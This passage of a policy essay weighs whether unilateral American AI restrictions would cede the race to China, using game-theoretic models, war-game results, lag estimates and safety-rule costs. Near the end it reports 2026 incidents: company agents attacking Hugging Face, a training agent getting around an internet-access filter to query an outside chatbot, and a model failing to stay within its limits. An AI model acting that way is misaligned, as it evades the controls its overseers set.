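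Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this response time changes during a pause. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could catch up. In his illustrative example, an agreement works only while a country has at least about seven months to respond, and the response time falls below that after about nineteen months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost thirty-two months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and speeds, and both countries might still race even when an agreement can work. But the calculation supports both sides of this dispute, since two countries might have plenty of chances to answer each other early in a pause and almost none near the end.

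The objection is also weaker outside the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the C = 6 table, a country that expects its rival to show restraint prefers to do the same, even if the two will never play again.

### Moves the other side can see

If one country moves first and the other can see what it did, the result depends on the game. When C is 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and American restraint is a mistake. It achieves nothing, because China gets 0.7 by racing and only 0.5 by matching. Opponents of unilateral limits have this case in mind. When C is 6, China gets 0.5 by matching and 0.3 by racing, so it matches out of self-interest. The United States can foresee this and should go first, because restricting itself is then the surest way to obtain joint restraint.

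For a unilateral restriction to lead China to adopt its own, China must be able to see the restriction and believe that it will last. A public law with outside inspectors is more convincing than a promise from a company that could resume training next week. In a game of chicken, a visible first move has the opposite effect, because the country that convincingly commits to racing forces the other to give way.

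### Promising to restrain if the other side does

Besides racing or restraining unconditionally, a country can promise to restrain for as long as its rival does and to race otherwise. Suppose for now that it can detect racing at once. When C is 2, two countries that make this promise get 0.5 each. If one makes it and the other races, both race and get 0.125 each, the same as if the promiser had raced from the start. Racing does better than the promise only against a rival that would restrain unconditionally, so people who say that China will never restrain on its own cannot object that racing would do better.

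Proponents of the argument can object that China would cheat. Suppose a cheat who escapes detection gets T, and one whom inspectors catch in time gets P. Cheating is then unprofitable if the chance of catching it is above 84 per cent at C = 0, or above 35 per cent at C = 2. At C = 4, a country has no reason to cheat even if it would escape detection. These figures illustrate Katzke and Futerman's point that the more governments fear a race, the weaker the inspections they can manage with.

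The two sides could also promise to share the prize, which Tan suggests would make coming first less urgent. If the winner in the example had to give the loser 30 per cent of its gains, the stag hunt would begin at C = 1.3 instead of 4, and restraint would become dominant at 3.1 instead of 8.5. However, a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay, so the loser would need a guarantee that did not depend on the winner's goodwill.

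### Misread payoffs

In a stag hunt, each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain itself. At C = 4.5, a country should restrain itself only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. This threshold falls to 38 per cent at C = 6 and 6 per cent at C = 8.

Suppose both governments have the payoffs for C = 6, but each thinks the other has those for C = 2. Each expects the other to race, so both race and get −0.475 instead of the 0.5 they could have had. Each also sees the other racing and concludes that it was right. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, an essay published in April 2026, Grace warns against this inference. People may be racing because it is in their interest or because they wrongly think it is, and watching them race doesn't reveal which. She compares the contest to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates.

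A government can misjudge how strong its rival is, as well as what its rival wants. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments can sincerely disagree about who is ahead in AI, and might go to war because each expects to win.

The United States could also trust China mistakenly. If the United States has the payoffs for C = 6 and restrains, but China has those for C = 2, China races. The United States then gets −0.6, compared with −0.475 if it had also raced. This loss of 0.125 is much smaller than the 0.975 lost through mutual suspicion in the previous case. But in these figures, defeat is no worse than 0. If defeat were worth −1, the loss from misplaced trust would be 0.6, and an American government that considered Chinese domination that bad would have good reason to want proof before relying on China's restraint.

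## Models of a race between a leader and a follower

Games with two countries and two moves treat the United States and China as equals. But the argument about China concerns a leader that fears losing its lead, and most real restrictions fall between a halt and full speed. Several published models add a lead, chance or degrees of caution. In some of them, the leader has room for a good deal of caution even if nobody else is cautious, but that result depends heavily on how much the caution slows the leader down.

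### Safety paid for in speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later ones have adapted. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team gets 0 from a disaster, 1 from its own success, and 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

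Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains nothing by trying to win as long as s is at most Δ/e. In the model's *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

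With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.6, and its precautions set it back by twice its lead. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would be accepting a 70 per cent chance of disaster to avoid a defeat it considers only half as bad. Premise 3 fails here, even though the follower is free to race and has promised nothing.

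This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a longer lead makes the leader safer. But the follower decides whether to sprint, so it is the follower's enmity that limits the leader's caution. Armstrong and colleagues do not draw this distinction, because they give every team the same enmity. Their reasoning implies that the caution an American lead allows depends on how much Beijing would mind an American victory. A policy that makes defeat more frightening for China reduces that caution. The model also caps enmity at 1, so it does not cover a government that would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

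### Knowing more about the rival

Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams with different amounts of information. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, a team can gain more by skimping on safety. The table uses their formulas to give the percentage chance of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
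|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but its rival is close. Two teams that know nothing each assume an even chance of winning, which in this example gives neither a reason to take extra risk. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but only when μ and enmity are both low.

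This finding complicates Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead, because the plan requires a government to measure the gap. If the gap is narrow and both sides learn this, both have more reason to hurry. The finding doesn't show that governments should avoid inspections, because the information in this model is about how able each team is, while a treaty's inspectors would mostly look for forbidden work. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

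### When a leader would pause

Roussel and colleagues adapted this approach in May 2026 to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, and four variables:

- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
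- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, falls on both states. C is relative to a safe win, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is the amount of luck in the race. When it is close to 0, even a small gap decides the winner.

Each state either pauses or races. Its safety level, the probability that it avoids causing a catastrophe if it wins, is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. If only one state races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ.

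The appendix compares each state's expected payoffs from racing and pausing, which gives four thresholds for C. A state pauses when C is at least the threshold shown.

| State | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P) − 1 | (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P) − 1 |
| Follower | (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))P − 1 | (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)P − 1 |

Together the thresholds produce four possible outcomes. Both states pause when C is high enough (Roussel and colleagues call this Safe Harmony), and both race when it is low enough (Preemption). Between these levels of C, there may be a range where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable (Trust), as Katzke and Futerman expect. There may also be a range where the leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion). The next table gives these ranges for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

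| Gap Δ | P (%) | Both race | Either is stable | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Reducing the winner's advantage lowers all the thresholds. More luck also favours restraint in most cases. If σ doubles to 0.2 in an even race, both states pause once C passes 2.2 instead of 8.9.

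### The leader pauses and the follower races

Opponents of unilateral restrictions fear Subversion. In this model, it arises when C is high enough that the leader pauses even if the follower races, but too low for the follower to pause too. Both conditions can hold only if the leader is well ahead. When σ is 0.1, the leader needs at least a 79 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. With W at its maximum, C must also be below about 4.2, because above that the follower pauses whenever the leader does, however far behind the follower is.

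Suppose Δ is 0.2 and C is 2. If both race, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If only the leader pauses, it wins 62 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls below 6 per cent because only the follower's system can cause one. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The follower exploits the leader's restraint, as predicted in premises 2 and 3, because its chance of winning is 38 per cent if it races and 12 per cent if it pauses too. Even so, the leader is better off than if it had raced. At C = 1, the leader would do slightly better by racing, with an expected payoff of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for pausing.

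This result depends on the model's assumption that a state that pauses can still win. Such a state must still be working towards superintelligence, more slowly and with complete safety, which is closer to pacing than to pausing. If a pause meant certain defeat, the leader could not reduce the danger by pausing while the follower raced, because the winner's system would carry a 15 per cent risk either way. The leader would then do better to race however large C was, as in any race where a second racer adds no danger. The model therefore supports a slight one-sided slowdown but not a one-sided halt.

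Two other assumptions affect the results. The first is that a state that pauses is completely safe, which is generous, since nobody knows how to guarantee that. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk of racing from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale, but such surveys are weak evidence about how much of the danger a pause would remove. The second assumption is that one of the two states always builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the states' chances of winning in their formulas always add up to 1. A real possibility that nobody could build it would presumably make racing less attractive.

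The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium. Anyone can check that the thresholds follow from the assumptions, so the affiliation is mainly a reason to scrutinize the assumptions. It is also a reason to be careful with the paper's claim that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. The evidence for that claim includes polls of Americans and Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI. Polls of Americans don't measure the value of C in Beijing, which determines whether China would match a pause.

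### Accelerating for a better chance

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, neither country can pause. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk reduction. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, which Abraham and colleagues define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to develop it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerated, both lose c.

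If one country accelerates alone, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, a country breaks joint restraint and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10 and B is 2, the gain is 1.6 when x is 0.3 but only 0.4 when x is 0.45, although the value of winning is the same.

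The gain from refusing a restriction therefore depends as much on how far the restriction would reduce America's chance of winning as on how much winning matters (A − B). Even for someone who thought coming second would be terrible, a testing rule that barely changed x would be worth accepting at a much lower level of danger than a pause would.

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, each country earns something from its unfinished technology until one of them succeeds. Suppose that each country keeps the same pace throughout, x is 0.3 and c is 1, so accelerating brings a net gain of 0.6 if the race ends in the current round. If each round has a 50% chance of ending the race, joint restraint holds only if a country earns at least 0.6 more per round under it than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 10%, the required difference falls to about 0.07, though it never disappears.

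Uncertainty about the pay-off normally encourages investors to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan therefore finds it puzzling that the United States and China are accelerating while admitting that the result could be a global catastrophe. He explains it with a model in which each country tries to act before the other, so waiting has a disadvantage that an investor without rivals would not face.

### When a common rule helps

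Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would improve a race and when it would make it worse. They modelled a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever has done better, rather than calculating an equilibrium, so successful behaviour spreads. Some developers always follow safety procedures, which takes money and time. Others never do and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts safely and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round.

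When the prize is large and near, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it s times sooner, and each loses its share with probability p. Developers as a group are therefore better off working safely when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes work 50 per cent faster (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

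Regulation helps between the two thresholds, 33 and 78 per cent, where developers take risks that leave them all worse off. Above that range developers are careful without regulation, and below it a safety rule prevents risks that are worth taking. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is distant and developers earn most of their income from their current products, safe behaviour can spread even when a little more risk would leave everyone better off. They suggest that regulators should encourage some risk-taking in that case.

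Three of the four researchers had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, though their results hardly favour regulation in general. They measure only the developers' welfare, including when a setback harms several developers at once. Counting possible harm to people outside the industry would strengthen the case for safety rules.

The model has limited relevance to premise 2 because its regulation applies to every racer. Congress could impose such a rule on American companies, but nobody can impose one on both the American and Chinese governments. The developers who copy their opponents more closely resemble a country that restrains itself and waits to see what its rival does. When the prize is near, they do no better against unsafe rivals than developers who are always safe, because they fall too far behind in the first round to win. A promise to resume racing if China races is therefore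 much less useful if China's head start would decide the result.

### People playing the race

In role-play exercises, people take the place of the calculating players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some of these choices secret. If a team completes a radically transformative AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and more safety research improves the odds.

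Many sessions went badly. When a team was about to deploy the final technology, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one well-resourced team usually broke the agreement in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the best outcomes needed years of trust-building and an agreement with strict verification. They also became more worried about war themselves, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

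These results give some support to AEI and Aschenbrenner, who expect cheating. They also count against Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would use its lead for safety, because even players who knew about the dangers did not stop at the last moment. But the game has victory conditions and a final turn, which encourage players to gamble at the end, and players don't have to live with the consequences as real leaders do. When there was a treaty, the facilitator also privately asked each team whether it wanted to cheat.

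The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. None of the in-person sessions was in China, and the description of China as more predictable than the United States reflects how mostly Western players imagined it. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged its moves and wrote up its lessons partly from memory, with written records for only 17 sessions. The exercises are more useful for finding overlooked possibilities, such as an attack by the side that is behind, than for estimating how likely they are.

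*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After exercises, in which participants discuss an AI crisis, guided by a simulated National Security Advisor, to learn how the United States should prepare. The exercises can reveal gaps in American plans, but they are less suited to testing whether China would match a US restriction, because no participant has the task of winning for China.

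### What the models assume

Most of the formal models treat each country as one person with one set of aims. In the role-plays, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, and a change of president could end an agreement. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party trying to stay in power may sacrifice the country's long-term interests. An American government might therefore be unable to sustain a pause long enough to persuade China.

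Adding competitors usually increases the danger. In the table for μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk at every level of enmity and information. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers also need regulation in a larger range of cases when more than two of them race for a prize they could reach soon. Merging teams would help, as would the agreement among American companies that Amodei wants. A deal between the United States and China that left out a capable third country would be less stable than it appears in the two-player models.

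In these models, the race also has a definite end. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, and in Roussel and colleagues', the race ends when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system. A careful winner would then face the follower's less careful system some months later, unless it used its victory to prevent that. Finishing first is also worth less if progress is gradual. The source of the greatest risk is unclear too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by security experts, considers whether it is the race itself or the ambiguous period before anyone has built general AI.

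In each formal model, all players face the same risks and assess them in the same way. This is why the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses alone only when it is far ahead. Suppose instead that the gap is only 0.1, and that American leaders put C at 5 while Chinese leaders put it at 2. The United States then pauses whatever China does, China races, and the American chance of winning falls from 73 to 38 per cent. The pause is still slightly better than racing by American estimates, though it is a serious mistake by Chinese estimates. Opponents of unilateral restrictions who think Beijing is less worried than Washington can therefore accept this model and still expect China not to match a pause.

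## How large the American lead is and what restrictions would cost

Premises 1 and 3 depend on the size of the lead and on the delay that each kind of restriction causes. Researchers have often measured the lead but have much less evidence about the delay.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch combines the results of many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model only has to win in 5 per cent of cases when the analysts resample the results. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.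 The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The estimated lag can therefore range from four months to more than eight, depending on how it is measured.

The comparison is between open and closed models, so it only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep models closed. Leaving those out probably made little difference in the spring, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. According to Epoch AI, four months may be too low an estimate because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading American companies do not always release their best models.

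CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. Much of the difference comes from private tests. The model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics problems, but on PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. By CAISI's overall ratings, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

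The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI shows the gap widening, while an index by the independent company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Its findings also do not always favour American companies. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's June model matches an American model from December overall, and one from February in cyber-attack skills.

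*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reached a similar result. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI put open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two American models had made in April.

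Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, trailed the best American models in cyber tests. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models reached step 28.5 of a 32-step network attack on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. However, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 reached first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. Its overall position was somewhere between these results, and thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind, and at least four.

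| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, with some private tests | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
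| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | At least 4, probably 6 |

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag on hacking at 6 to 7 months. A technologist had told NDTV in July that "soon there won't be a gap at all". The October estimate counts against that prediction, but the two institutes used different tests, so their figures do not prove that the gap has grown. Every estimate in the table is shorter than the one-year lead that Trump claims.

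Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which publishes the annual AI Index, among those who say China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. A small percentage gap can coexist with a lag of many months, because both countries' models score close to 100 per cent on an easy test. DeepSeek's model, for example, nearly mastered the mathematics problems but was far behind on PortBench.

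The estimates in months are also weak evidence for the argument about China, because they measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, and the argument depends on how long China will need to reach today's American level. Suppose American models are 8 points ahead and have gained one point a month, so that they were at the current Chinese level eight months ago. Chinese models would reach today's American level in four months if they gained two points a month, but in sixteen if they gained half a point a month. The two measures agree only if Chinese models gain those 8 points as quickly as American models did.

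A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 equalled an American model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. By then, the best closed model scored 60, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

### Why the gap in chips is larger

The American lead is longer when measured in computing power. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this amounts to a lead of one to two years.

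His conversion is plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed number of chips could make up a tenfold disadvantage in about 25 months. A developer that also trains on three times as many chips each year would increase its *effective compute* (the combined result of more chips and better algorithms) ninefold a year, and could make up the same disadvantage in about 13 months. An r-fold disadvantage takes ln(r)/ln(G) years to make up, where G is the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

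By the same formula, with ninefold growth, a six-month lag between models corresponds to a ratio of only three. So either Chinese developers get more from their chips, or the total number of chips exaggerates the American advantage in training, and probably both are true to some extent. American companies use many of their chips to answer customers' questions, and competing laboratories split the rest to train their own models.

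Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about eleven times as much computing as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high less than six months later (148.2 against 150). Musk's Grok 4 may have taken 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Half a year of better algorithms would reduce the computing needed by a factor of only about 1.7, so Moonshot must have made up the rest of the difference in other ways, such as distillation, clever engineering or preparing its model for the benchmarks. The figures for the two American models are speculative, but only a very large error would change this conclusion.

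This evidence weakens Alexander's claim that Chinese models show no clear advantage in efficiency. The chip gap still matters, because computing power also determines how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve. If AI systems take over much of the research, a country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many artificial researchers. The chip gap may therefore be a better guide to the future lead than to the present one.

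### What safety rules cost

Alexander then asks how much of the advantage safety rules would use up. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, all written in 2025. They would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause a mass disaster, and tell the government about any that could.

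He estimates the cost of testing from the annual budgets of two non-profit groups that do similar work, $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He raises the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and devices that report where chips are, which he expects safety advocates to demand next. At 2 per cent, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

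By the same conversion, a 2 per cent loss of computing power delays the United States by three to seven days. On these figures, premise 1 is false for the rules he considers, because a delay of a week is immaterial when the lead is at least four months.

The testing budget is his most reliable input. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by Anthropic's models at its simulated network attack, or less than $1,000 for ten. Running a test costs far less than paying the people who design it. One per cent of a $25 billion training run would be $250 million, more than twelve times the combined budgets of METR and Apollo.

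The size of the training run is less certain, and it matters because testing costs roughly the same for any model. For a company training a $1 billion model, $25 million of testing equals 2.5 per cent of the training cost. Such rules therefore burden a challenger more than they burden OpenAI, which partly supports Bessent's complaint that regulation protects large laboratories. The laws Alexander describes reduce this problem by applying only to the biggest companies.

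His weakest input is the 1 per cent figure, which comes from conversations with unnamed people. It also expresses delay as a sum of money, though a company cannot recover a lost month by spending $250 million. Government tests of Chinese models offer a rough independent check on the length of the delay. The British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI's broader report on GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. A law requiring companies to wait for such tests might therefore delay each release by one to three weeks.

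OpenAI released five models between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026, so a two-week wait before each would have added up to ten weeks in less than six months. But OpenAI could have trained the next model while outsiders tested the last one, so its research would have slowed only if the law also stopped its own engineers from using an untested model. Such a law is conceivable, because companies increasingly use new models to build their successors. It would slow research much more than the laws Alexander considers.

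Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. If ten rules each added 10 per cent, they would double the cost of training and halve the American advantage. That loss would be equivalent to four to eight months, about as long as the whole American lead on benchmarks. His argument is therefore strong when applied to the rules that legislators were debating in 2025, but it has little bearing on a long series of stricter ones.

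He also excludes rules on how businesses use AI, and these may do more damage. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, makes schools, hospitals and companies assess their systems for discrimination every year and let people appeal decisions. Alexander fears that small firms would give up on AI, and he thinks China hopes to win by using AI more widely rather than by building the best model. If so, the argument about China applies better to such laws than to safety tests. But the argument's most serious supporters worry about who builds superintelligence first, which these laws barely affect.

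Alexander thinks that safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights from theft, and devices that locate chips would help stop smuggling. These benefits are speculative, but they need not be large to outweigh a delay of a few days. Chinese developers must also comply with their own government's rules, which further reduces the net disadvantage.

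| Restriction | What it holds up | Approximate loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, audits and chip location at Alexander's 2 per cent | Part of the training budget | 3 to 7 days |
| Waiting for outside tests before release | Sales, and research if it covers internal use | Up to 1 to 3 weeks for each model |
| Licensing | Training or release | As long as officials take to decide |
| Pacing at half speed for six months | All capability work | 3 months |
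| Pause of six months | All capability work | 6 months |

The last two rows assume that China continues at full speed. A pause might shorten the lead slightly less than the table shows if American companies kept buying chips during it and could start a larger training run as soon as it ended. But Alexander's reasoning about percentages doesn't apply to either row. A six-month pause would use up the whole lead on most of the benchmark estimates.

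NDTV reports that David Sacks saw the progress of Chinese models in July as a reason not to slow American AI with excessive regulation. A shorter lead makes a pause more dangerous, but it does not increase the delay a testing rule would cause, and losing a week would still leave most of a four-month lead.

### What the 2026 pauses showed

American companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 without a promise from Chinese developers to do the same. This was the closest thing yet to an experiment in unilateral restraint.

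According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

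OpenAI's second pause was wider. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, stopped other training and testing of its most capable models and all use of those models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

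Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a narrower step. The company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks.

American developers have not visibly lost ground to Chinese developers so far. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from four American companies. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. This 18-point gap was twice the gap in June, although Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring in the meantime, which lowered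 the Chinese models' scores somewhat.

But this is a weak test of premise 3. Estimates of the lead differ by months, so a loss of two weeks would not show up in them. OpenAI's competitors also continued most of their work, and the American lead depends on whichever company is in front. If Anthropic is level with OpenAI, the United States loses none of its lead when OpenAI alone stops. A company takes months to turn a training run into a product, so the models on sale in November are weak evidence about work that stopped in September.

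The pauses show that a company can stop some of its training for a few weeks, for safety reasons and without waiting for China, and still release a leading model soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if every American company stopped for six months. OpenAI's second pause would be a better test if it lasted long, but its effect on the gap would be hard to separate from that of the export controls the government tightened in the same season.

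### Does the follower slow down too?

Premise 3 would be weaker if Chinese developers depended on American progress. The FBI and two other American agencies said on 8 September that Chinese companies had extracted abilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. The agencies have an interest in making this accusation, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. thezvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude to make Kimi K3, but that this explains only part of the model's quality. Kimi K3 is also the largest open model so far, and thezvi suspects that its size accounts for many of the gains.

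Kimi K3's uneven results fit this account. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why it did so badly at hacking. A distilled model can learn only from the answers the original model gives, and American companies block many dangerous requests to the public versions of their models. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a shortage of chips or different training tasks could have produced the same weakness.

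Chinese developers can also read published research and hire people who know the methods. Alexander believes that most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. It is hard to say how much of China's speed depends on this. If 30 per cent of Chinese progress depended on copying and American companies worked at half speed, China's speed would fall to 85 per cent of its current level. A six-month American lead would then last about seventeen months, compared with twelve if China's speed did not change.

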